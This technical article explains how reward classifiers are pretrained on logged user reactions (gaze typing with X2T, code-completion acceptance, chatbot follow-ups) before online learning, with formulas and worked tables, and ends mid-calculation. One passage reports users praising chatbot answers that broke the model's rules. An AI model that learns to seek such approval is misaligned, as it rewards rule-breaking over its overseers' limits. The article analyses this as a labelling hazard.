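# Pretraining a reward classifier on logged user behaviour before a system learns online

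## Why systems that learn from their users have little feedback

Some computer systems act on a person's behalf and learn from the person's reactions. Designers can pretrain a reward classifier for such a system on logged reactions to an older one, then put the new system into use and keep training it. The clearest example is a typing interface for people who cannot use a keyboard.

With that interface, a person types by looking at words on a screen. The screen shows eight words in a circle, and a webcam photographs the person's eyes as they look at the one they want. The interface uses the images to pick a word and types it. If the word is wrong, the person deletes it with a backspace, using a separate device such as a button or a breath-operated switch. Otherwise, they go on to the next word. Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2022) built and tested this interface in *X2T*. The camera image is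 the input, the chosen word is the action, and the backspace, or its absence, is the reaction.

Such a person usually already has an interface, called the default system. In the gaze study, it was software that estimated where on the screen the person was looking and selected the nearest button. Participants calibrated it by looking at each of the eight buttons in turn, and it stayed fixed after that. It could not correct itself during use because calibration requires pairs of eye images and true targets, and nobody tells the software which word the person meant. Collecting more pairs would require interrupting the typing to have the person look at known targets again. Ordinary typing can still produce a log, which is a collection of records that each contain the eye image, the word the interface chose, and whether a backspace followed.

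A log of this form is enough to train a reward classifier, a model that predicts the probability that the person will accept an action *u* for an input *x*. This probability is written *p*(*r* = 1 | *x*, *u*), where the reward *r* is 1 if the person keeps the word and 0 if they delete it. A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action for a given input. A simple policy would type the word with the highest predicted chance of acceptance. X2T's policy also takes the default system's estimate into account.

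Theorists call this sort of problem a contextual bandit. At each step the system receives an input, picks one action and learns the reward of that action only. The restriction is costly. When exactly one of eight words is right, a word that the person keeps reveals the right answer, but a backspace rules out one candidate and leaves seven. Calibration with known targets would have supplied the answer every time. The usual measure of failure is regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best action:

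regret = Σ [ *r*(*x*, best action) − *r*(*x*, action taken) ], summed over all interactions.

In the gaze study, the word the user wanted was always among the eight options, so the best action would have earned a reward of 1 each time. If users delete every wrong word and no right ones, regret equals the number of backspaces over the life of the interface. Each mistake the system learns from puts a wrong word in a user's sentence.

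Designers can get some of those mistakes from the log of the default system the person has already been using. They mark the deleted actions 0 and the rest 1, then train the reward classifier on the labelled log. This is offline pretraining, and it requires no live interaction. They then deploy the new system with the pretrained classifier and continue training on the person's reactions to it, which is online learning. Gao and colleagues' reason for pretraining is that the amount of training data depends on how often the person operates the interface, and a classifier that has already learned from the log should need less live interaction to reach its best accuracy. How much this helps depends on which kind of feedback is scarce.

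### Few interactions from one person

In the gaze study, each interaction (looking, seeing the chosen word and deciding whether to backspace) took about 4 seconds on average. Each of the 12 participants completed 250 interactions in a phase, so about 17 minutes of steady attention produced 250 examples, which is very few for training a neural network. Other people's data can't easily be substituted because eyes, cameras and rooms differ.

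Even 17 minutes is a lot to ask of some users. The same paper includes a pilot study with one participant, whose input was neural activity recorded by electrodes on the surface of the brain. Three sessions over about two weeks yielded 4,897 samples, but that count overstates the amount of feedback, because the software stored a sample for every half-second of signal and each selection used several samples. The researchers paused the sessions when the participant tired. Because time was so limited, they also cut the display from eight buttons to four and had the computer generate the backspaces.

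Controlling a robot takes even more data. In *ASHA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) studied an interface that lets a person direct a simulated robot arm with their eyes. The person presses a button at the end of each attempt to mark success or failure, so the system gets only one piece of feedback for many small movements. According to the paper, training an assistive interface from such sparse rewards typically takes many hours of interaction, partly because the system has to learn to move the arm and interpret the person at the same time. Chen and colleagues also used pretraining, but of a different kind. The system first learned a range of arm movements with no person involved, so it only had to learn to interpret the person's gaze during the live phase.

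### Few clear verdicts

The typing interface gets feedback on every selection if we count a word the user doesn't delete as accepted. A chatbot gets feedback less often, because most of what people write next is unrelated to the answer they just received.

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent count of feedback in users' follow-up messages. It sampled 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. A language model sorted the follow-up message in each exchange. About 82% were neutral, 17% were negative (the user pointed out an error, for instance) and 1% were positive. The researchers then read 200 of the sorted cases themselves. Of the neutral messages, about 86% were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. The other 14% were follow-up questions on the same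 matter, which may or may not hint at approval.

These proportions depend on the sorting rules. Peng and colleagues told the model to rely only on strong, explicit evidence and to label follow-up questions without a clear cue as neutral. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, sorted messages from the same collection differently. They classed 26.51% of all user messages as renewed attempts that carried feedback, 40.40% as new requests, 4.77% as plain repetitions and 1.25% as positive feedback. The rest were the opening messages of conversations, which cannot be reactions. Without those, renewed attempts with feedback make up about 36% of follow-ups and positive feedback about 1.7%. Much of the difference between 17% and 36% probably comes from the definition, since Jin and colleagues' category includes messages that only refine a request or add a detail.

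The share of messages containing feedback is higher still when long conversations are annotated by hand. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations, counting rephrased requests and calls for clarification as negative feedback. By that definition, more than half of the user turns late in a conversation contain feedback. The claim that four in five messages contain no feedback therefore holds only under a strict definition and as an average over all messages. The scarcity of positive feedback is a more robust finding, since it appeared in all three studies.

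A reward classifier has to learn what acceptance looks like as well as rejection. If people rarely express acceptance, the designer must infer it from weaker evidence, often silence. Silence is fairly good evidence in typing, because a typist who leaves a wrong word in place spoils their own sentence. It is weaker evidence in chat, where users lose nothing by staying silent. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes an answer but does not copy it. If the designer treats copying as the mark of approval, the log will not distinguish this user from a disappointed one.

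### Why asking for ratings does not fill the gap

Designers can collect explicit feedback by asking users for a judgement, for example with a thumbs-up button. Implicit feedback is a reaction that users give in the course of ordinary use, such as a deletion, a copy or an acceptance.

Users seldom rate a system's responses. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's programmers use internally. The 372 programmers in their sample, all fairly regular users of the tool, took about 36,000 turns with it. About 200 of those turns (0.6%) received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or roughly one rating for every two programmers. Nam and colleagues attribute this to a lack of motivation to interrupt one's work. The logs cannot establish the motive, but the explanation is plausible, and Liu and colleagues also start from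 the view that direct requests for feedback can be disruptive.

When the Google researchers had a language model judge the tone of each programmer's next message instead, they found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many. Nearly all of the additional signals were negative (7% of turns were negative and 1% positive). The model's judgement agreed with human readers in 75% of a hand-checked sample, so the increase in signals came with some loss of accuracy.

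Explicit feedback works better when someone has agreed to spend time giving it. In Knox and Stone (2009), *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, a person watches a program play Tetris, or drive a simulated car up a hill, and signals approval or disapproval of what it does. The program fits a model to those signals and picks the action with the highest predicted approval. This framework, TAMER, resembles a reward classifier because both predict how a person will respond to an action, but a TAMER trainer's job, unlike a user's, is to give feedback. In the Tetris sessions, trainers were told to press "p" or "n" for the last piece while the next one was falling. They had about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the real session, with nothing else to do in that time, and some could win a prize for training the best player. Even trainers like these could not be assumed to stay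 attentive, and Li, Hung and colleagues, in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, later studied how the program's own behaviour could elicit more and better feedback.

Typing an email by gaze is already slow, and rating every word would give the user a second task. Backspaces can provide feedback without this extra work, because the user has to delete wrong words anyway. This feedback also remains available for longer than a trainer's feedback to a TAMER program, which can act alone once its training is over. The typing interface needs its user's input for every word, so the user is there to react for as long as the interface is in use.

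TAMER and X2T also handle missing feedback differently. TAMER makes no update when the trainer gives no signal, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may already be satisfied. X2T counts the absence of a backspace as acceptance, which gives it a label for every interaction but assumes that people reliably delete mistakes.

### No reactions yet to the newest version

A system can have an enormous number of users and still be short of the reactions it needs. Cursor is a coding tool, renamed Grok Build in November 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion to accept or ignore. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. At four seconds a word, a gaze typist working eight hours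 every day would need about 150 years to make that many selections. (Tab does not show a suggestion on every request, so the number of reactions is smaller, but the gulf remains.)

Yet the method that Jackson and colleagues chose requires on-policy data, meaning data generated by the same version of the system that is being trained. The method makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely, and its calculation is valid only if the current version produced those suggestions. Each update creates a new version, so all the reactions already collected concern the old one. The company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release the new version and collect enough reactions for the next update. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours for Composer, the company's coding agent. The cycle begins with billions of tokens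 (fragments of text) from people using the current version.

A system with heavy traffic can wait for more feedback. The coding tool lacks data on its newest version, but it collects that data by the afternoon. A gaze typist who never paused would make only 1,800 selections in two hours, so a system that learns from one typist is short of data of every kind. It also lacks data on any new version of itself, because every logged reaction is to a word that the default system picked.

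Here a reward classifier has an advantage over a method that needs on-policy data. It predicts how the person will react to a given word for a given eye image. If the reaction depends only on those two things, it does not matter which system chose the word, so old records can be used to train a new system. These records are useful only where the log has coverage, meaning that it contains the actions the new system will take in the situations where it will take them. If the default system never picked the bottom word on the screen, the log would contain no record of anyone accepting it.

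## Turning logged reactions into training labels

X2T labels each typed word by what the person did next, using 0 if they deleted it and 1 otherwise. The label has to come from this reaction because the eye image and the word typed by the default interface don't show whether the word was right. A system trained only on pairs of images and words would learn to imitate the default interface, including its mistakes. The same rule applies to logged and live data, so one classifier can train on both.

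Gao and colleagues assume that users can backspace without help from the interface, tend to delete wrong words, and tend to leave right ones alone. The researchers could check the last two assumptions because they had told participants which sentences to type. In 98.6% of interactions, participants deleted a mistake or left a correct word in place. The rate may be lower in ordinary use, because people writing their own emails are more likely than people copying a set sentence to change their mind and delete a word the interface picked correctly, or to keep a wrong word because it will do.

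To measure how many wrong labels X2T could tolerate, the team reran it on the recorded gaze data and flipped each label with a fixed probability. X2T outperformed the default interface over a wide range of error rates and did worse only at 50%, when the labels were random. A short calculation explains why. If a word's true chance of acceptance is *p* and a random fraction *ε* of the labels are wrong, the average label is

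*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)*p*.

If 20% of labels are wrong, a word with a 90% chance of acceptance has an average label of 0.74, and a word with a 10% chance has an average of 0.26. The better word still has the higher average, but the gap is smaller than it would be with correct labels, so the classifier needs more data to detect it. If 50% are wrong, both averages are 0.5 and the labels contain no information.

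This reasoning covers only errors that affect all words alike. Suppose a user never corrects "a" where they wanted "the". Every such record gets the label 1, and the classifier learns that the mistake is acceptable. More data of the same kind would only make its prediction more confident. A test with randomly flipped labels cannot show how habits like this one affect X2T.

### How much one reaction reveals

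Even when every label is correct, a kept word narrows the possibilities far more than a deleted one. Information theory measures this narrowing in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the possibilities shrink. With eight equally likely words, an acceptance gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits, nearly 16 times as much information as a rejection, which gives log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. The user would have to reject seven different words for the same eye image to give the same 3 bits, but in practice they look at the screen again after a backspace and the camera takes new images.

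An accurate default interface produces a log with more complete answers than a poor one does over the same number of selections, but with fewer examples of the mistakes that the new system is meant to correct.

The calculation works only if there is exactly one right word. Many different replies might satisfy a chatbot's user, so even a positive reaction to one reply provides little information about the others.

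### When the person does nothing

X2T counts inaction as acceptance, while code completion tools count it as rejection. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studies GitHub Copilot, which displays suggested code in grey when a programmer pauses. If the programmer keeps typing instead of pressing a key to accept the suggestion, the log records a rejection. Both rules make sense because they match what happens by default. X2T keeps the word if the typist does nothing, and Copilot's suggestion disappears unless the programmer accepts it.

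A chatbot's answer stays on the screen whatever the user does, so the lack of a reaction is ambiguous. Labelling every uncopied answer 0 would train the classifier to treat satisfied users who copied nothing as disappointed.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* proposes a method called ImplicitRM for this problem. It treats a copy as the product of two hidden yes-or-no facts:

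observed reaction = true preference × whether the person reacts.

A copy appears in the log only if both are 1. The chance that the second is 1 is the reaction propensity. Suppose that for some answer the probability of satisfaction is 0.8 and the reaction propensity is 0.3, and that the two are independent. Users then fall into four groups:

| Group | Satisfied | Inclined to react | Log shows | Share of users |
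|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, active | yes | yes | a copy | 24% |
| Positive, passive | yes | no | nothing | 56% |
| Negative, active | no | yes | nothing | 6% |
| Negative, passive | no | no | nothing | 14% |

Three of the groups look identical in the log. Together they make up 76% of users, so the probability that a silent user is satisfied is 0.56/0.76, or about 74%. Labelling a silent user's record 0 would therefore be wrong about three times in four. Labels from typing are far more reliable. If an interface gets 30% of words wrong, and the user deletes 98% of the wrong words and none of the correct ones, fewer than 1% of the kept words are wrong.

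ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a language model. One estimates the probability of satisfaction, *p̂*, and the other estimates the reaction propensity, *ê*. For each record the method first computes a weight *w*, the probability that the user was satisfied given what the log shows. The weight is 1 for a copied answer. For an uncopied answer it is

*w* = *p̂*(1 − *ê*) / (1 − *p̂ê*),

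apart from a small constant that the method adds for stability. This is the calculation that gave 74%. The method then adjusts the preference network to reduce

loss = −[ *w* log *p̂* + (1 − *w*) log(1 − *p̂*) ],

averaged over all records. In the example, a silent record counts as 74% of a satisfied user and 26% of a dissatisfied one. The propensity network has a matching loss, whose weight is the probability that the user was inclined to react (for the silent record, 0.06/0.76, or about 8%). After each adjustment the method recomputes the weights and repeats. The paper proves that the preference loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss one would compute from people's true preferences. The proof requires correct weights, however, and the method computes its weights from the same two estimates that it is still learning.

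For the tests, the researchers took three public datasets of rated chatbot answers, split the ratings into good and bad, and hid some of the good ones to imitate silence. They then measured how well each method recovered the true labels of a test set. The table gives R², the share of the variation in those labels that the predictions account for:

| Dataset | Silence labelled 0 | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
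|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer treating silence as rejection, and several older methods also make this change. ImplicitRM adds a few more points, though other methods had lower mean absolute error on the first two datasets. The improvement is larger when satisfied people react less often. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the naive labels was about 0.65 when 10% of good answers drew a reaction and about 0.10 when 90% did.

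The tests used simulated users, who were simpler than real ones. In the paper's motivating example, people copy factual answers but rarely copy small talk, however much they enjoy it. In the simulation, according to the appendix, the chance of a reaction depended only on whether the answer was good or bad, and the researchers then hid positive reactions at random. Every satisfied user was therefore equally likely to react, whatever the question. When the researchers froze the propensity network, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.65, and they take this as evidence that propensities varied. A more modest reading is that a badly set propensity worsens the results even where the true one is constant among satisfied users.

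### Separating preference from the habit of reacting

The worked example used separate values for satisfaction (0.8) and reaction propensity (0.3), but a log contains evidence only of their product, a copying rate of 24%. Swapping the two values gives the same rate, but then only about 8% of silent users (0.06/0.76) are satisfied. The same rate could also arise if everyone were satisfied and 24% copied, or if 24% were satisfied and all of them copied. More records would make the estimate of the copying rate more precise, but they wouldn't separate satisfaction from propensity.

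Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, state that preference and propensity cannot be separated in general. They prove that if both are logistic functions of the input (a weighted sum of its features passed through an S-shaped curve), the reaction rates across all inputs determine the two functions, but not which is preference and which is propensity. To tell them apart, the researchers assume that the preference function has the larger weights in total. Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023) make the same assumption in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*. Roughly, it means that satisfaction varies more with the features than the habit of reacting does. That could easily be false for chatbots if most answers are decent and the kind of question strongly affects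 whether users copy an answer.

The combined objective in ImplicitRM has the same value if its two networks are swapped, so the formulas don't determine which network will learn preference. The test scores indicate that training produced the right assignment on the simulated data, but real logs would have no true labels to check the assignment against.

Designers can learn more by using information from outside the log. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) considers cases in which some items are certain to be positive. If a designer knew of answers that satisfy everyone, the share of people who copied them would be the reaction propensity. If copying rates differ between kinds of conversation, the designer would need such answers for each kind.

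Varying how the system presents its answers can also help, as research on search engines shows. People click on a result only if they notice it, and they notice results near the top of the page more. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) analyses a common model that adds a score for a result's position to a score for its relevance and converts the sum into a click probability. If a page only ever appears in first place, raising its relevance score and lowering the score for first place by the same amount changes no prediction. This ambiguity goes away if the same page or similar pages sometimes appear in other positions, provided that these overlaps link all the positions together. A chatbot could similarly vary something that affects copying but not the quality of the answer, such as the prominence of the copy button. If the default system always presents its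 answers in the same way, its log has no such variation.

The most direct remedy is to ask a random sample of silent users whether they were satisfied. This interrupts users, which implicit feedback was supposed to avoid, but only a few of them. If those who reply resemble those who do not, several hundred replies could be enough to estimate the share of silent users who were satisfied, which cannot be estimated from silent records alone, even millions of them.

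### What the log leaves out

All these methods estimate reaction propensity from the log, which omits some causes of a reaction. Copilot's log records the time, the code the tool used as its prompt, the suggestion, and whether the programmer accepted it. It does not record whether the programmer was reading the suggestion, thinking about something else or looking at documentation.

Mozannar and colleagues measured how much leaving out the programmer's state reduces the accuracy of predicted acceptance. They used data from an earlier study in which 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled their state at each of 1,096 suggestions, choosing from twelve options. When tested on held-out programmers, models were 61.9% accurate without the state and 83.6% accurate with it. Some of the increase may come from hindsight, because the programmers labelled their states afterwards, from records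 that included what they had done. But a gap of more than 20 points suggests that many rejections have little to do with the suggested code. The same suggestion in the same file could be labelled 1 if the programmer was waiting for it and 0 if they never looked at it. Tools in actual use have to make predictions without the state, including the filter that the same researchers designed to withhold suggestions likely to be rejected.

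A fuller log can recover part of what is missing. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and webcam-estimated gaze of 59 paid workers as they read chatbot answers. For 695 questions, the workers saw two answers side by side and stated which they preferred. Models that used only the text predicted the choice about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding mouse and gaze features raised this to 64%, which would still leave more than a third of the labels wrong. Mouse data helped more overall, largely because readers have to scroll through long answers, while gaze helped more with short ones. The 64% may be slightly too high, since the researchers chose the 50 most useful features from all the data before running the test. The workers also had to judge every answer before they could continue, and people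 who know they will have to judge an answer may read it differently.

### Reactions in the user's own words

A chatbot user's complaints and thanks give the designer more information than silence does, but there are so many messages that a language model has to pick them out. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with their own hand annotations of whole conversations. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. Praise was especially hard to detect, and only about a quarter of the messages the model labelled as positive were labelled correctly.

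A correctly detected reaction can also be a poor guide to quality. LMSYS, one of the two collections in the study, comes from a site where people test and compare chatbots. Many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get a model to break its rules, and the users were pleased that it had. Labelling those answers 1 would reward the wrong behaviour, and this danger grows once a system is trained to obtain such reactions.

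Liu and colleagues then tested whether the feedback could improve two small language models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. They first used a training method that makes praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. Mistral improved, and the improvement was clear with the WildChat data. Vicuna's score on WildBench, a set of long, complex requests, fell from 26.0 to 24.3 with WildChat and to 21.3 with LMSYS.

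Next they used the text of the complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the criticised answers, once from the original request alone and once with the user's complaint included, and the small models were trained on the results. Including the complaints raised scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions. On WildBench it lowered them in all four, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8. One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench requests are already clear, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. If so, many complaints in the log are reactions to a vague request as much as to a bad answer, but a label of 0 attributes them entirely to the answer.

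### People who signal satisfaction differently

Every rule so far assigns each reaction a fixed meaning for all users, but people differ in how they react. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of online news in which 15% of clicks were on articles that the reader strongly disliked, and another in which older users clicked more than three times as often as younger ones.

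In interaction-grounded learning, the system sees an input, takes an action and receives feedback, but has to work out for itself which feedback indicates success. This is possible only if the feedback is related to the hidden reward in some regular way. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea with the example of a prosthetic arm that adapts to its user's control signals. It assumed that feedback depends on the reward alone, so that everyone reacts to every success in the same way. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) allowed feedback to depend on the action as well. Maghakian and colleagues instead allowed it to depend on the person. They assumed that users may differ from one another, but that each user expresses satisfaction in the same way whatever the system showed them.

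Their method tries to guess the action from the reaction. Imagine a news site that shows a reader one of ten articles at random, so that each has a 10% chance. If the reader is indifferent to most articles, and reacts to all of those in the same way, their reaction says little about which one they saw. The researchers prove that if a person is indifferent more than half the time, a reaction that expresses indifference can at most double the probability of any article. So if a reaction raises one article's probability from 10% to 35%, the reader cannot have been indifferent to it. (The proof also assumes that a given person's reaction always reveals their attitude without ambiguity.)

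A strong reaction could still mean delight or disgust. To tell them apart, the designer has to identify at least one signal that is definitely negative, such as a dislike button, and estimate how often unhappy people use it. The unknown reaction propensity therefore still matters, though less, as a constant that the designer sets by hand.

Maghakian and colleagues tested the method on data from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users. The service's existing system used a reward formula that engineers had built by hand. A version of the method that treated every strong reaction as satisfaction produced about a third more dislikes than the existing system. The version that separated delight from disgust showed no clear difference from the existing system in clicks, likes or dislikes. This is a respectable result because the method had no access to the hand-built formula,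 but a service that already has such a formula has little reason to switch.

The approach may be more useful where no obvious rule exists. X2T requires a user who can work a separate switch to delete words. For people who cannot, Gao and colleagues suggest deriving the feedback from facial expressions or brain activity, which are likely to differ between people. The assumption of consistency is also easier to accept here than in news, since a typist's frown at a wrong word probably depends little on the word itself.

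## Training the classifier and using it to choose actions

Once every record in the log has a label, X2T trains the reward classifier like any other model that makes yes-or-no predictions. The classifier is a neural network, and *p* below stands for its output *p*(*r* = 1 | *x*, *u*). Gao and colleagues adjust the network's weights to reduce the binary cross-entropy loss,

loss = −Σ [ *r* log *p* + (1 − *r*) log(1 − *p*) ], summed over the records.

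If the classifier gives a word probability *p* of being kept, the record adds −log *p* to the loss when the user kept the word and −log(1 − *p*) when they deleted it. At *p* = 0.9, these values are 0.11 and 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. The loss also favours accurate probabilities over yes-or-no guesses. If users kept seven out of ten words in records that the classifier cannot tell apart, an output of 0.7 gives the lowest total loss for those records. X2T needs accurate probabilities because its policy multiplies the classifier's output by another probability.

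### From the log to live use

In the gaze study, the log for each participant held 250 records from that person's own session with the default interface. A second study used handwriting. The researchers took stored pen drawings of single characters from 60 people, distorted them, and replayed them as if the person were writing a sentence, with the computer deleting every wrong character. The log for each writer held 1,000 records. In both studies the classifier trained on the log first. The general recipe is to train to convergence, the point at which more training no longer reduces the loss, and for handwriting this meant 20 passes through the log. The resulting weights are the classifier's starting point when the new interface goes live. From then on, each interaction has five steps:

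1. The user provides an input, such as ten webcam images taken over one second.
2. The interface chooses an action, using both the classifier and the default system.
3. The user deletes the result or carries on.
4. The interface stores the input, the action and the label (0 or 1) in a buffer of live records.
5. The classifier takes one gradient step, a small change to its weights in the direction that reduces the loss on a batch of up to 128 records from the buffer.

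Each batch comes from the whole buffer, so one reaction contributes to many steps. The steps begin once the buffer holds 4 records in the gaze study or 100 in the handwriting study, so a gaze session of 250 interactions includes 247 steps. Gao and colleagues do not explain these minimums, but a step based on one or two reactions could easily move the weights in an unhelpful direction. In the handwriting study, the buffer keeps only the latest 500 records.

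### Whether the log stays in the training data

The published description of X2T is not entirely clear on whether the log stays in the buffer with the live records or affects the new interface only through the pretrained weights. *XT2*, a 2020 workshop version of the same work, states explicitly that live training starts from the pretrained weights and uses only data collected online. The settings in the later version fit this reading. If the buffer had contained the log from the start, the minimums of 4 and 100 records would have had no effect, and the cap of 500 would have immediately discarded half of the 1,000 handwriting records.

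The workshop version retrains the classifier to convergence after every interaction, starting each time from the pretrained weights. The published version takes a single training step from the current weights, which takes less computation and avoids fitting the classifier almost perfectly to the first few live reactions.

If online training starts from the pretrained weights but doesn't reuse the logged data, the log's influence fades as the classifier trains on live data. This is partly an advantage for someone typing by gaze, because data logged half an hour earlier may reflect a different head position or different lighting. The drawback is that the classifier can forget what it learned from the log. A user might type 500 characters without a single "z", and the updates that improve recognition of the other letters also change the weights used to recognise "z".

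A designer who keeps the log has to decide how much weight to give it. Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made the opposite choice from X2T. Their interface, ORBIT, lets a person steer through a simulated space by gaze. Half of each training batch comes from the log and half from live use, to prevent forgetting. This even split gives each live record much more weight than each logged one at first. With 1,000 logged records and 10 live ones, each live record appears 100 times as often as each logged one. If the designer pooled the records instead, the live ones would make up about 1% of the data.

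Pooling can go badly wrong when the log is misleading. Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits*, give an example with two actions. In the old data the first action costs 0.50 and the second 0.55, but in live use the second costs only 0.45. A standard algorithm that prefers whichever action might plausibly be cheapest, and gives old and new data equal weight, becomes so sure that the second action is worse that it stops trying it. It then collects no evidence to the contrary. The researchers prove that, with enough old data, the time until the first trial grows exponentially as the gap between the costs shrinks. Their remedy is to train several policies with different weightings of old and new data, including one that ignores the old data completely, and to follow the weighting that has done best on live data so far. (Their old data gave the cost of every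 action, so it was richer than a log of reactions.)

Research on simulated robots also gives reason for caution about dropping the log. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that several methods lost nearly all their skill at a kitchen task when live training began without the log. Keeping the log prevented this but slowed later learning. They solved the problem by letting the pretrained system act for 5,000 steps before changing any weights, then training on live data alone. The earlier methods collapsed because they learned to predict long-run reward and calculated part of each training target from their own earlier predictions, so one underestimate led to another. X2T can also forget what it learned in pretraining, but its underestimates cannot compound in this way because its targets are the user's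 actual reactions.

*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers stay close to the pretrained policy if it performs better than the behaviour in the log, and reuse the log if it performs worse. The framework's predictions were correct in 45 of 63 settings and the opposite of what happened in only 3. X2T starts out about as accurate as its default interface. For such ties, the framework predicts that the choice hardly matters, but this was its least reliable prediction, correct in only two of eight cases.

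### Combining the classifier with the default system

A classifier trained on 250 records makes many mistakes, so X2T does not rely on it alone. Suppose that the default system picks each action *u* with probability π̄(*u* | *x*), and that the user keeps it with probability *p*(*r* = 1 | *x*, *u*). If we know only that the user kept the action, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it was *u*:

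*p*(*u* | *x*, *r* = 1) = *p*(*r* = 1 | *x*, *u*) π̄(*u* | *x*) / Σ [ *p*(*r* = 1 | *x*, *v*) π̄(*v* | *x*) ],

where the sum runs over all actions *v*. X2T uses this distribution as its policy. The denominator is the same for every action, so the rule is usually written

π(*u* | *x*) ∝ *p*(*r* = 1 | *x*, *u*) π̄(*u* | *x*).

In words, the new policy is proportional to the classifier's acceptance probability times the default system's probability. Here is the calculation for three buttons:

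| Button | Default system | Classifier | Product | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 0.33, and dividing each by 0.33 gives the last column. Counting gives the same numbers. In 1,000 interactions like this one, the default system would pick the three buttons 500, 300 and 200 times. Users would keep 100, 210 and 20 of those choices, so button 2 would account for 210 of the 330 kept choices (64%).

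If the classifier has learned nothing and gives every button the same score, the new policy equals the default system, which makes the rule a safe way to start. If the default system gives a button zero probability, the product is zero whatever the classifier predicts. The default system therefore needs to spread its probability across the actions. If it reported only its top button, with probability 1, the classifier could never change the choice.

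The default system's factor in the product can also include other knowledge. For handwriting, Gao and colleagues multiplied an image recogniser's output by a language model's prediction of the next letter, so after "th" the interface is more likely to choose "e" even if the drawing is unclear.

The rule does not always select the action that the user is most likely to keep. Suppose the default system assigns two buttons probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the classifier estimates the probabilities that the user will keep them as 0.4 and 0.6. The products are 0.32 and 0.12, so the system chooses the first button, although the classifier rates the second higher. If the classifier were perfect, the default system's factor could only make the choice worse. Both factors also depend on the same image, so multiplying them can count the same evidence twice. The practical reason for using the rule is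 that the default system can correct an inaccurate classifier. In the handwriting study, accuracy was lower throughout when the researchers replaced the default system's factor with equal probabilities. In the brain-implant pilot, they omitted the factor and instead initialized the classifier with the default interface's network weights.

Once an interface has calculated the new policy, it can draw an action from it at random or always take the most probable one. In the handwriting study, the interface drew at random. If the classifier's numbers in the table are right, users would keep 51% of the buttons drawn at random, and 70% if the interface always typed button 2. Random drawing causes more mistakes, but it collects reactions to buttons that the interface would otherwise ignore. In the gaze study, Gao and colleagues found that random drawing did not substantially improve exploration and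 could lower accuracy, so they always took the most probable button.

### What a rejected button reveals about the others

The designers of X2T also built a fact about typing into the classifier. In their experiments exactly one action is right for each input. The probability that the user keeps a button is then the same as the probability that it is the right button, and across all the buttons these probabilities must add up to 1. So the classifier gives each button a score *z* and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax:

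*f*₁ = exp(*z*₁) / [ exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + exp(*z*₃) ],

and likewise for the other buttons. Raising one probability necessarily lowers the rest, and the reverse.

Suppose the classifier's probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, as in the table, and the interface types button 2. The user deletes it. The loss for this record is −log(1 − *f*₂), and its gradient has one component for each score:

- button 1: −*f*₂*f*₁ / (1 − *f*₂) = −0.7 × 0.2 / 0.3 ≈ −0.47
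- button 2: *f*₂ = 0.7
- button 3: −*f*₂*f*₃ / (1 − *f*₂) = −0.7 × 0.1 / 0.3 ≈ −0.23

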